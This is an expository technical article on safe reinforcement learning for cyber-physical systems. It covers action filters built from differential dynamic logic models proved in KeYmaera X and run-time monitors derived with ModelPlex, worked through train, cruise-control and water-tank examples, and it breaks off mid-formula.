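# Safe reinforcement learning with action filters derived from differential dynamic logic models

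## Reinforcement learning and the logic of physical systems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting, observing the results and adjusting its behaviour. It can train controllers for cars, trains, robots and aircraft, but a program that learns by trial and error will eventually try something dangerous. One remedy is to put a filter between the learner and the machine. An expert first writes a mathematical model of the machine and of the control choices meant to keep it safe. A theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, then verifies that these choices keep the modelled machine safe. During training, the filter compares each proposed action with the model and allows only the actions that the proof covers. The models are written in differential dynamic logic, or dL, which combines the statements of a programming language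 with the differential equations of physics.

### Learning by trial

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem the learner observes a *state*, such as the position and speed of a train, and picks an *action*, such as braking. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The learner looks for the policy that maximises

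$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} R(s_i, a_i)\Big],$$

the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less.

The learner usually starts without the probabilities or the reward function. It learns an action's effects by taking it, so it must sometimes take actions other than the one that looks best so far, which is called *exploration*. Q-learning, a simple algorithm for this setting, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the total reward from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the learner moves the entry for the previous state and the action it took there towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the new state.

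A bad trial wastes a little time in a board game, but on a railway it can kill people. A controller may cause several collisions during training even if it ends up driving very well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly as unacceptable. Training in a simulator helps only as far as the simulator matches the machine. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on robotic hardware, but still describes safe exploration as a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

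An obvious idea is to make accidents expensive. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists a reward function that penalises unsafe actions among the common approaches, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula, which it uses as a baseline for comparison:

$$r_k^{\text{pen}} = r_k^{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{x_{k+1} \notin \mathcal{S}\}.$$

The last factor equals 1 if the next state $x_{k+1}$ lies outside the safe set $\mathcal{S}$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in one version of the baseline and 1000 in another. The penalty applies only once the system has left the safe set, so a learner that starts without other knowledge must leave it to learn that doing so is penalised. A weight of 1000 increases the penalty but does not make it come earlier. Even after training, the learner maximises a sum in which enough small gains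 can outweigh a rare loss.

Physical systems make it harder to learn safety from penalties because the decision that makes an accident unavoidable often comes well before the accident. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) describes a car that follows another too closely, brakes too late and hits it. By the time the driver brakes, the car physically cannot avoid the crash, and the mistake was to keep accelerating moments earlier. A learner penalized at impact must work out which earlier action was to blame, probably over many impacts. A designer who wants no impacts at all needs to test each action before it takes effect, accounting for everything that could follow from it. Writing such a test requires a language that can describe all of those possible outcomes.

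### Hybrid programs

A train under computer control changes in two different ways. The computer sets the acceleration at separate instants, and between those instants position and speed change continuously under the laws of motion. Researchers call such a mixture a hybrid system, and a *hybrid program* is a description of one. Feng and colleagues build theirs from seven constructs:

| Notation | Construct | Effect |
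|---|---|---|
| $x := e$ | assignment | gives $x$ the value of $e$ and leaves all else unchanged |
| $x := *$ | arbitrary assignment | gives $x$ some real number, with no restriction on which |
| $?Q$ | test | continues if $Q$ is true, otherwise discards the run |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | choice | runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | sequence | runs $\alpha$ and then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | repetition | runs $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero |
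| $x' = f(x) \,\&\, Q$ | differential equation with a domain | changes $x$ at the rate $f(x)$ for some length of time, while $Q$ stays true |

A hybrid program does not specify which branch of a choice runs, how many times a loop repeats or how long the system follows a differential equation, so it describes a set of possible runs. Platzer (2016), in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, defines the program's meaning as a relation that pairs each starting state with every state that some run can reach from it. This is called *nondeterminism*, and it differs from chance because the alternatives have no probabilities attached. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, defend leaving probabilities out. A disturbance with a probability of 5 per cent may occur at some point on a long drive, so a safety analysis has to cover it as well as the likely ones,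 unless a probabilistic answer is good enough.

The test is the construct that people used to ordinary programming are most likely to misread. A failed test discards the run that reached it, so only runs that pass all their tests count; it does not represent an error in the system under study. Tests and choice together can express the conditional "if $Q$ then $\alpha$ else $\beta$" as $(?Q;\alpha) \cup (?\neg Q;\beta)$. An arbitrary assignment followed by a test restricts a variable to a range of values. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, let a train controller choose its acceleration this way, with a program of the form $a := *;\ ?(-b \le a \le A)$, which permits every value from full braking to full acceleration without specifying which to choose.

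A train on a straight track follows two equations, $x' = v$ and $v' = a$, which mean that its position $x$ changes at the rate of its speed $v$, and its speed changes at the rate of its acceleration $a$. If $a$ is negative, the equations alone would eventually make the speed negative and send the train backwards, which brakes do not do. The domain condition $v \ge 0$ rules this out. The model can stop following the equations at any moment while this condition still holds. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (2019) contrasts this with a typical while loop, which can exit only when its condition has become false.

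A domain can also limit time. The program resets a clock with $t := 0$, lets it run with $t' = 1$, and adds $t \le T$ to the domain, so that the motion stops and the controller runs again after at most $T$ seconds. Platzer remarks in the 2012 survey that systems without such a bound on the reaction time are rarely safe, since the model would then include runs in which the train accelerates for an hour before the controller can react.

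### Every run and some run

In dL a hybrid program can stand inside a logical formula. The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after all runs of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that $P$ is true after at least one. *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2023) gives the usual pronunciations, "box" and "diamond". Either one defines the other, because some run ends in $P$ exactly when it is false that all runs end in not-$P$. A small example from Platzer's survey is

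$$v \ge 0 \wedge A \ge 0 \;\rightarrow\; [\,a := A;\ x' = v,\ v' = a\,]\; v \ge 0.$$

If a car starts with a speed of zero or more and does not slow down, its speed never becomes negative. The formula is *valid*, meaning true in every state. If braking replaced $a := A$, the formula would be false, because these equations have no domain constraint to keep the speed from falling below zero.

Safety is expressed with the box, because a single bad run is enough to refute it. Platzer wants a proof because no finite number of test drives can establish a claim about infinitely many possible situations. The diamond expresses what a system can do. For example, one of Platzer's formulas states that for every point on the road, some position of the stoplight lets the car get past that point. Such a claim is worth proving separately, because a car that never moves would also satisfy the requirement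 never to run a red light. The diamond can also be used to rule out controllers that have no runs. If every branch of a controller ends in a failed test, the controller has no runs, so any claim about all its runs is trivially true. Feng and colleagues therefore also require a proof of $\langle\text{ctrl}\rangle\,\text{true}$, which means that the controller allows at least one action, for the states in which their controllers operate.

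### The braking train

Most safety claims in dL about a controlled machine have the same shape:

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}.$$

The formula means that if the condition init holds at the start, then the condition safe holds after any number of rounds in which the controller makes a choice and the physical world then changes. Here, ctrl lists the choices the controller may make, and plant describes how the physical world changes between choices.

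Feng and colleagues fill in this pattern with a train that must not pass a point $e$. The example derives from Platzer and Quesel's model of the European Train Control System, in which a track-side computer grants each train by radio a stretch of track, its *movement authority*, and may later extend it. Platzer and Quesel prove that trains cannot collide if each one stays within its authority and the authorities never overlap. This makes it worthwhile to study a single train and a single point, the end of its authority:

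$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{init} &\equiv A > 0 \wedge B > 0 \wedge T > 0 \wedge x + \tfrac{v^2}{2B} \le e\\
\text{ctrl} &\equiv (a := -B)\ \cup\ \big(?(x + vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e);\ a := A\big)\\
\text{plant} &\equiv t := 0;\ \{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ t \le T \wedge v \ge 0\}\\
\text{safe} &\equiv x \le e
\end{aligned}
$$

A train at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2B$ to stop when it brakes at rate $B$, so init means that the train starts where full braking would still stop it in time. In ctrl, the driver (human or software) may always brake at $B$, but may accelerate at $A$ only if a test passes. The test compares $e$ with the sum of the train's present position, the distance it would cover in $T$ seconds of acceleration, and the braking distance from its new, higher speed. The plant moves the train for at most $T$ seconds, never backwards, and returns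 control.

A hypothetical train travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and the control cycle lasts one second, the acceleration test requires 20 + 0.25 + 210.125, or roughly 230.4 metres. With 300 metres left before $e$, the train may accelerate or brake. With 220 metres left, it must brake. With 190 metres left, init already excludes its state, and braking would stop it ten metres past $e$.

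The plant may stop at any moment up to $T$, so "after all runs" in the formula covers every instant within a control cycle, including its end. The train therefore cannot pass $e$ and return between two checks. Because $A$, $B$, $T$ and $e$ are symbols, a single proof holds for every train and every stretch of track for which init is true.

### What the proof leaves to the learner

With 300 metres left, ctrl permits both braking and accelerating, and the formula doesn't rank them. A policy that brakes at every opportunity satisfies the formula but leaves the train stopped on the track. Feng and colleagues leave this choice to reinforcement learning, which can search for a specific policy that does well on speed, energy use and passenger comfort, while the filter overrides acceleration whenever the test fails.

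The proof carries over to such a policy because the box modality covers all runs of ctrl and plant. These include the runs that any particular policy produces, whether it is clever, random or half trained, as long as it takes only permitted actions and the plant describes the real train correctly. The controller part is written permissively because the learner can never use an action that ctrl leaves out, however good it might be. But each action that ctrl includes must also be proved safe, so a more conservative model is easier to verify but may make the train overly cautious.

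Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, proposed this division of labour under the name *justified speculative control* (JSC), and presented it as the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning. They observe that verification seldom identifies the most efficient of the safe actions, and that finding it takes considerable extra work, which the learner can do. Before training, an expert writes the dL formula and proves it with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. A procedure called ModelPlex then derives two run-time tests from the formula. The *model monitor* tests whether the whole model permits an observed change of state, and the *controller monitor* tests whether the controller part permits a proposed action. At each training step, the model monitor first checks the latest change of state. If the change fits the model, the controller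 monitor removes all actions that the proof does not cover, and the learner chooses among the rest. If it does not fit, the filter is lifted and the learner may choose any action. The machine then carries out the chosen action and the learner updates its estimates. Fulton and Platzer do not prescribe a learning algorithm, but they used Q-learning in their own experiments, on a car that follows another car.

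## How experts write and prove a safety model

An expert must fill in the formula $\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}$ for each machine. For the train, the safety condition comes from the railway's rules, the differential equations from elementary mechanics, the constants $A$, $B$ and $T$ from engineering limits, and the actions from the available controls. The expert must also work out the conditions under which each action is safe, and a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, survives every control cycle and implies safety. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) write in *CESAR* that engineers are good at laying out a model and listing its actions, but that finding the exact conditions is much harder. They also write that most first designs are incorrect and need fixing before a proof succeeds.

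### Deriving the acceleration test

A train that brakes at rate $B$ from speed $v$ stops after $v/B$ seconds. Its average speed on the way is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/2B$. If it first accelerates at $A$ for $t$ seconds, it travels $vt + At^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + At$, from which it needs $(v+At)^2/2B$ to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe if

$$x + vt + \tfrac{At^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+At)^2}{2B} \le e \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T.$$

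A computer on the train cannot try every value of $t$, so it checks only the worst case. Since $v$ is never negative and $A$ is positive, the left side grows with $t$, and the worst case is accelerating for a full cycle, $T$. Substituting $T$ for $t$ gives the acceleration test in the train's controller.

Suppose a train with $A = 2$, $B = 4$ and $T = 1$, in metres and seconds, is travelling at 10 metres per second. If it accelerates for one second, it covers 11 metres and reaches 12 metres per second, from which it needs 144/8 = 18 metres to stop. It therefore needs 29 metres of free track to accelerate safely. Braking immediately takes 100/8 = 12.5 metres. With 28 metres left, the train must brake, because accelerating for a second would leave 17 metres for an 18-metre stop.

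Much of the gap between 12.5 and 29 metres comes from the length of the control cycle. If the controller could decide ten times a second, acceleration would require only about 14 metres. For a given cycle, the test is as permissive as it can safely be. Kabra and colleagues point out that if braking forever cannot keep this train safe, no other strategy can. Any looser test would at some point let the train reach a state from which it cannot stop in time.

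### Proving safety with an invariant

The loop in the formula can repeat any number of times, so a proof cannot go through the rounds one by one. It uses induction instead. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, set out the rule that KeYmaera X applies. Given a loop invariant Inv, the prover has to establish three formulas:

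$$\text{init} \rightarrow \text{Inv}, \qquad \text{Inv} \rightarrow [\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}]\ \text{Inv}, \qquad \text{Inv} \rightarrow \text{safe}.$$

Inv has to take speed into account, so the safety condition $x \le e$ is not enough. A train one metre short of $e$ at 10 metres per second satisfies that condition, but no permitted action can keep the train from passing $e$. Feng and colleagues use $x + v^2/2B \le e$, which means that the train can still stop in time, together with the conditions that $A$, $B$ and $T$ are positive.

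*The invariant holds initially.* It is the same formula as init, so there is nothing to calculate.

*Each cycle preserves it.* The controller has two branches, and the proof treats each separately. If the train accelerates, it has passed the test, and the derivation above shows that a train that passes the test can still stop in time at every moment of the cycle. If it brakes for $t$ seconds, its new position plus its new stopping distance is

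$$x + vt - \tfrac{Bt^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v-Bt)^2}{2B} = x + \tfrac{v^2}{2B}.$$

The terms in $t$ cancel because each metre the train travels while braking reduces its remaining stopping distance by one metre. After braking for one second from 10 metres per second, the example train has travelled 8 metres and slowed to 6 metres per second. It now needs another 4.5 metres to stop, and 8 + 4.5 equals the original stopping distance of 12.5 metres.

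*It implies safety.* A stopping distance is never negative, so $x \le x + v^2/2B \le e$.

### What KeYmaera X automates

KeYmaera X applies general axioms that break a program into smaller parts. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) gives two of them, which state that $[\alpha;\beta]P$ is equivalent to $[\alpha][\beta]P$ and that $[\alpha \cup \beta]P$ is equivalent to $[\alpha]P \wedge [\beta]P$. Other axioms turn a test into an assumption and an assignment into a substitution. For the train's preservation step, this produces one goal for braking and one for accelerating, each containing a differential equation. The equations have polynomial solutions, so the prover can replace them with those solutions. This leaves a statement about real numbers that begins "for all $t$".

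At this point the prover uses *quantifier elimination*, a procedure that turns such a statement into an equivalent one without quantifiers ("for all" or "there is"). The procedure works for every formula that combines polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers with logical connectives and quantifiers. Such formulas are therefore *decidable*, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether they are true. Once someone has supplied the invariant, all three of the train's proof obligations reduce to this kind of formula. However, the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, as Kabra and colleagues note, so a few more variables can make it too slow to use.

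No algorithm decides all of dL, since a loop with ordinary arithmetic in it can imitate any computer program. This is one reason why the invariant usually comes from a person. Differential equations whose solutions are not polynomials also need more thought. One technique avoids solving them by looking only at rates of change. During braking, the quantity $x + v^2/2B$ changes at the rate

$$v + \tfrac{v}{B}\cdot(-B) = 0,$$

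so it keeps its initial value. Logicians call a formula that stays true along a differential equation in this way a *differential invariant*. A program called Pegasus searches for such formulas automatically. Kabra and colleagues use it for a skydiver who must keep below a maximum speed, a problem whose equations their arithmetic cannot solve exactly.

Accounts differ on how much of the work people must do. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, write that KeYmaera X can prove dL theorems automatically, while Hellwig and colleagues write that complicated systems typically demand substantial interactive effort. KeYmaera X can prove the train model automatically once the invariant is in place. A model with a dozen variables and nonlinear equations is more likely to need substantial interactive effort.

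The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks every step of a proof, whether a person or a program found it. As Prebet and Platzer (2026) describe in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, its soundness depends on a small core program that derives each step from axioms by substitution. A mistake in the proof-search code can make the search fail, but it cannot make a false formula pass. Arithmetic is an exception, because KeYmaera X relies on a decision procedure that its users have to trust.

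### A car that follows another car

Fulton and Platzer ran their 2018 experiments on a model of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit the one ahead. They use relative coordinates, which replace two positions and two speeds by a single gap and a single relative velocity. This keeps the Q-learning table small. With $r$ for the gap, $w$ for the relative velocity and $a$ for the relative acceleration, the model as printed in the paper is:

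$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{init} &\equiv A > 0 \wedge B > 0 \wedge T > 0 \wedge r \ge 0 \wedge r \ge \tfrac{w^2}{2A}\\
\text{ctrl} &\equiv (a := A)\ \cup\ \big(?(r + wT - \tfrac{BT^2}{2} - \tfrac{(w-BT)^2}{2A} \ge 0);\ a := -B\big)\ \cup\ (?(w = 0);\ a := 0)\\
\text{plant} &\equiv \{r' = w,\ w' = a,\ c' = 1\ \&\ c \le T\}\\
\text{safe} &\equiv r \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

A negative $w$ means that the cars are approaching each other. $A$ is the acceleration that pushes the cars apart, which the following car achieves by braking harder than its leader, and $-B$ lets the gap close. The controller can always choose $+A$ without a test, and Fulton and Platzer remark that it could satisfy the model by doing so every time and letting the gap grow. After the train example, an engineer could easily mistake $A$ for pressing the accelerator and build a filter that always allows the driver to speed up.

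The test for $-B$ is the train's acceleration test with $e - x$ replaced by $r$, $v$ replaced by $-w$, and $A$ and $B$ exchanged. The proof also carries over, with $r \ge w^2/2A$ as the invariant, provided that no cycle lasts longer than $T$. Unlike the train model, the model in relative coordinates assumes that the follower can produce the relative acceleration $A$ whatever its leader does, even if the leader makes an emergency stop.

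### Valid proofs of the wrong formula

The printed cruise-control model does not correctly express the condition that no cycle lasts longer than $T$, because no assignment in the formula resets its clock $c$. If $c$ starts at 0, the cars can move for only $T$ seconds in total over all rounds. After that, the loop can repeat, but no more time can pass. The train's plant, by contrast, begins with $t := 0$, which restarts the clock in every round.

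This formula can be proved even for some bad controllers. Suppose a designer forgets the stopping distance and tests only whether the gap stays open for the coming cycle, $r + wT - BT^2/2 \ge 0$. Let $A$, $B$ and $T$ all be 1, with a gap of 3 metres that closes at 2 metres per second. The faulty test permits $-B$, and a second later the gap is half a metre and closes at 3 metres per second. Avoiding a collision would take 4.5 metres. In the model without a reset, the clock has reached $T$ and the gap stays at half a metre forever, so the faulty controller counts as safe.

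The printed initial condition does not fix the starting value of $c$. If $c$ starts at $-10$, with the same constants, a gap of 10 metres and no relative velocity, a single cycle can last 11 seconds. The controller may choose $-B$, and the cars then collide after about 4.5 seconds. The formula is therefore false as printed, and a sound prover would reject it. Adding $c = 0$ to init would make the formula true, but it would cover only the first $T$ seconds. Adding $c := 0$ to the loop gives the claim that Fulton and Platzer evidently intended. The omission may be only a printing error, and anyone who wants to reuse the model should compare it with their technical report, CMU-CS-17-127, and their code. Prebet and Platzer, who study how to carry a proof over when someone edits a model, give a small example of the same problem. The program $?x = 0;\ x := 1$ is harmless when it runs once, but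 inside a loop it blocks the second iteration.

The introductory example of Hunt and colleagues, in which a moving point at position $x$ must not hit an obstacle at position $o$, contains a different slip. The printed formula uses the safety condition $x - o > \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin for perception errors. The initial condition already places the point more than $\varepsilon$ past the obstacle, and the domain $v \ge 0$ prevents $x$ from decreasing. The point therefore cannot move toward the obstacle, and the formula is true for every controller, including one that accelerates without any test.

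Measuring the distance as $o - x$ makes the claim meaningful but false. Once the sign is corrected, the test is the same as the train's, except that the fixed acceleration $A$ is replaced by any acceleration $a$ between $-B$ and $A$. The test assumes that the point keeps moving for the whole cycle. Let $B$ be 4, $T$ be 1 and the speed half a metre per second, with 0.1 metres left before the margin. The test allows gentle braking at $a = -1$ because it requires only 0.031 metres, a figure that is too low because the formula treats the point as rolling backwards after it stops. In the model, the point stops after half a second and stays there, 0.125 metres further on and inside the margin. The train avoids this problem because it can only accelerate or brake fully. It doesn't stop while accelerating, and under full braking the formula reduces to the true stopping distance. The error may not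 have reached the models behind the experiments of Hunt and colleagues, but a prover would have exposed it as soon as someone corrected the sign.

Selvaraj and colleagues looked for errors of this kind systematically, using a self-driving car that must stop for stationary obstacles. KeYmaera X proves one of their models safe even though its controller, like the faulty one above, does not account for the stopping distance. In this model, the environment chooses a new position for the obstacle in each round, under the assumption that the car still has room to brake. The assumption hides the controller's error, though it seems fair because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of it. Suppose the car is stationary one metre from the obstacle, and the controller lets it accelerate at 1.8 metres per second squared for one second. The car is then 0.1 metres from the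 obstacle but needs 0.54 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. A real obstacle would stay where it is, and the car would hit it. The assumption excludes every run in which the obstacle stays there, so the proof covers only runs in which the obstacle moves far enough away for the car to brake.

To fix this, Selvaraj and colleagues require a second proof, that in every state the invariant allows, the environment can still leave the obstacle where it was. The weak invariant $x \le x_c$, where $x_c$ is the obstacle's position, fails this check. A stronger invariant that includes the stopping distance passes, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the safety proof fails, as it should. When they add the missing stopping distance to the controller's test, making the test the same as the train's, both proofs succeed.

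In another of their models, the assumptions about the car's ordinary driving software are so strong that the safety controller never has to do anything. Proving that the model has at least one successful run does not reveal this fault, because the model has many successful runs. To detect it, Selvaraj and colleagues delete the controller from the loop and try the proof again. If the invariant still holds after every cycle, the original proof gave no evidence about the controller. The printed example of Hunt and colleagues would fail this check immediately. Neither check can show that the equations and constants match a real car, which requires measurements.

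### Software that finds the conditions

Since the tests and the invariant are the hardest parts to write, several groups have tried to compute them. CESAR, a tool by Kabra and colleagues, takes a model in which these formulas are left blank. The user supplies the actions, the differential equations, the safety condition and the basic assumptions. CESAR then looks for a *control envelope*, a part of the controller that permits as many safe actions as possible.

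CESAR treats the problem as a game. One player chooses the actions and tries to stay safe for ever, while an opponent decides how long each cycle lasts, up to $T$. The ideal invariant describes all the states from which the first player can win. The game has no fixed end, so CESAR cannot compute this set directly. It starts by requiring the first player to pick one action and keep to it, which for the train is braking. The endless loop then reduces to a single stretch of braking, and CESAR obtains the condition that the distance to $e$ exceeds $v^2/2B$. From this invariant it derives the test for each action, which permits the action if one cycle of it keeps the system within the invariant. CESAR thus automates the derivation that gave 29 metres.

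Some problems require a change of action. In one benchmark, a robot that can move only left or down must turn a corner in a corridor. Moving down forever is safe in the vertical part, but in the horizontal part the robot must first move left and then switch to moving down in time. CESAR therefore also analyzes strategies with one switch, two switches and so on. It finds that the robot can make the turn only if it travels less than the corridor's width in one control cycle.

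Kabra and colleagues tested the tool on eight problems. On a laptop, it took 14 seconds for the train problem and at most 49 for any other. KeYmaera X then proved all eight results correct, taking 9 seconds for the train. The researchers report that six of the results are optimal, meaning that no more permissive solution exists, but they did the optimality tests by hand. The other two results are for the problems whose equations have no exact solution in arithmetic. Quantifier elimination takes so much computation that the method is limited to fairly small models. One of the eight problems would have exceeded a 20-minute limit if the tool had not simplified its formulas along the way.

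Permissiveness matters here for more than efficiency. Kabra and colleagues note that a control envelope whose invariant no state satisfies is always a valid solution, but such an envelope is useless. CESAR also guards against some of the mistakes above. Its plant template includes the clock reset, so a user cannot forget it. It would accept a distance with the wrong sign, but it would then return "true" as the test for every action, which should make the user suspicious.

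Numerical software handles more variables than quantifier elimination can, but its results come without proof and may be wrong because of rounding errors or bugs. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use it to compute an envelope, which they then certify in dL. The envelope is a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape with flat faces that can be described compactly by a centre and a list of directions. A proof rule reduces safety for all time to two claims about a single control cycle: the motion stays within the safety limits throughout, and the controller again has a permitted action at the end. Proving each claim means showing that one zonotope lies inside another. A fast numerical solver searches for a small set of numbers that demonstrates this, with some slack for rounding, and KeYmaera X checks only a few linear conditions on them.

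They apply the pipeline to a point mass and a jet engine, each with two state variables, so the examples do not yet test how well it scales. In both, they confirmed from plots that one zonotope lies inside the other, though they note that their theorem would give a formal proof. The point mass also raises a question about the formula. The numerical software allowed for disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second in the position equation, but the error bounds in the dL part grow by only about a millionth of a metre per second, which is so narrow that they can only describe motion without the disturbance.

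## Turning the proved model into run-time checks

A train's computer cannot run a proved dL formula directly, because the formula leaves choices open and contains a differential equation. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, instead check at every step whether some run of the proved model leads from the previous state to the present one. Their method reduces this question to arithmetic and proves each reduction correct. They reject the easier check of the safety condition alone, because that condition becomes false only after the train has passed $e$, when it is too late to react. They also reject checking the loop invariant alone, because once it is false the proof no longer covers the controller, and the invariant does not describe how the real machine moves.

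### From a formula to arithmetic

Fulton and Platzer illustrate the two monitors in their 2018 paper with a car on a straight road. The car has position $p$ and speed $v$, and it either accelerates at $A$ or coasts:

$$v \ge 0 \wedge A > 0 \;\rightarrow\; [\big((a := A \cup a := 0);\ \{p' = v,\ v' = a\}\big)^*]\; v \ge 0.$$

The printed program has no clock, but the printed model monitor uses elapsed time, so the derivation here adds $t := 0$ and $t' = 1$ to the plant.

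ModelPlex marks the values after a step with a plus sign and replaces the box with a diamond:

$$\langle(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*\rangle\,(p = p^+ \wedge v = v^+ \wedge a = a^+ \wedge t = t^+).$$

This formula means that at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. It is false for most pairs of states, so no prover can prove it in general. ModelPlex attempts the proof anyway and simplifies the formula as far as the axioms allow. The arithmetic that remains unproved becomes the monitor, which the machine's computer evaluates with measured values.

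The simplification begins with the loop. If one round of the model explains the change, then the repeated model explains it too, so testing a single round is enough. The choice then becomes an "or" with one side for each acceleration, and the assignments become substitutions. On the accelerating side, this leaves a differential equation with $a = A$. ModelPlex replaces the equation with its solution, which turns the question into whether there is a duration $T \ge 0$ such that

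$$v^+ = v + AT, \qquad p^+ = p + vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2}, \qquad t^+ = T.$$

The last equation identifies $T$ with the clock reading, so ModelPlex substitutes $t^+$ for $T$ and the words "there is" disappear. With the coasting side treated in the same way, the model monitor is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\big(t^+ \ge 0 \wedge a^+ = A \wedge v^+ = v + At^+ \wedge p^+ = p + vt^+ + \tfrac{A(t^+)^2}{2}\big)\\
\vee\ &\big(t^+ \ge 0 \wedge a^+ = 0 \wedge v^+ = v \wedge p^+ = p + vt^+\big).
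\end{aligned}
$$

The controller monitor has to give its answer before the car moves. A differential equation can run for zero time, so ModelPlex may skip it as long as its domain condition is true at the start. For the car, this leaves

$$(v^+ = v \wedge p^+ = p \wedge a^+ = A)\ \vee\ (v^+ = v \wedge p^+ = p \wedge a^+ = 0).$$

The controller may set the acceleration to $A$ or to zero, but may not change the position or speed. The controller part of the car's model contains no tests, so the monitor accepts the same two actions in every state. For the train, the monitor would keep the acceleration test, so its result would depend on the speed and the distance left.

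Suppose the car has $A = 2$ and travels at 10 metres per second. After one second of acceleration, the model monitor requires a speed of 12 metres per second and a distance of 10 + 1 = 11 metres. If the sensors report 12 metres per second and 11.5 metres, the first line of the monitor is false. The second line is also false, because a coasting car would still be travelling at 10 metres per second, so the observation fails. A car that accelerated steadily at 1 metre per second squared would fail too, and the controller monitor would already have rejected that action. Neither case threatens the safety condition, which is only that the speed never becomes negative. The monitors test whether the proof applies to what the car does, so they also reject harmless behaviour that the model leaves out.

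For such a short program an engineer could write the monitor by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer show how easily this goes wrong. Their main example is a water tank with level $x$ and maximum $m$, in which a controller chooses the inflow $f$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds:

$$f := *;\ ?\big(-1 \le f \le \tfrac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\big);\ t := 0;\ \{x' = f,\ t' = 1\ \&\ x \ge 0 \wedge t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

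A reader might copy $t := 0$ into the monitor as $t^+ = 0$, and the monitor would then reject every step that takes any time. Another likely mistake is to check the domain condition $x \ge 0$ only at the end of the step, although it must also be true at the beginning. The derived monitor avoids both errors:

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \tfrac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\ \wedge\ x^+ = x + f^+t^+\ \wedge\ x \ge 0\ \wedge\ x + f^+t^+ \ge 0\ \wedge\ 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

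### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

A monitor is *sound* if the model permits every step that passes the monitor, and *complete* if every step that the model permits passes. ModelPlex guarantees soundness because each new formula in the derivation implies the one before it. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the first state satisfies the initial condition and every pair of successive observations passes the model monitor, then every observed state satisfies both the loop invariant and the safety condition.

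Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that rejects everything is sound. A sound monitor's usefulness depends on how close it is to being complete. Some of ModelPlex's steps are equivalences and lose nothing, but others, such as removing the loop, work in only one direction. Suppose the car accelerates for one second and coasts for the next, and the computer misses the reading in between. It then compares two states in which the speed has risen from 10 to 12 metres per second and the car has travelled 11 + 12 = 23 metres. Two rounds of the model can produce this change, but a single round cannot, because reaching 12 metres per second takes one second of acceleration and only 11 metres. The monitor therefore raises a false alarm, rejecting a change that the model permits.

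Fulton and Platzer (2018) describe the controller monitor as true "if and only if" the controller part permits the action, but warn that one-way steps can make a monitor conservative. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) defines both monitors by soundness alone. A false alarm from the controller monitor blocks a safe action. In justified speculative control, a false alarm from the model monitor is more serious because it lifts the action filter.

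### Motion without an exact solution

The car's monitor depends on the solution of its differential equation. Mitsch and Platzer prove that ModelPlex can always produce a model monitor if the controller and plant contain no further loops and the equations are solvable. Many machines do not meet the solvability condition. For instance, the equations for a car on a curve contain the sine and cosine of its heading, which quantifier elimination cannot handle.

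A safety proof can use a differential invariant instead of a solution, because it only has to show that the motion stays within a safe region. The model monitor, however, has to establish that the motion can reach one particular state, and a state inside the region may still be unreachable.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, avoid the problem by checking only what the safety proof needs. Their example is a small robot at distance $d$ from an obstacle. It can choose any speed $v$ up to a maximum $V$, or stop, and it decides again within $\varepsilon$ seconds. The exact model monitor would require $d^+ = d - vt^+$. The researchers replace this with

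$$0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon\ \wedge\ d^+ \ge v(\varepsilon - t^+),$$

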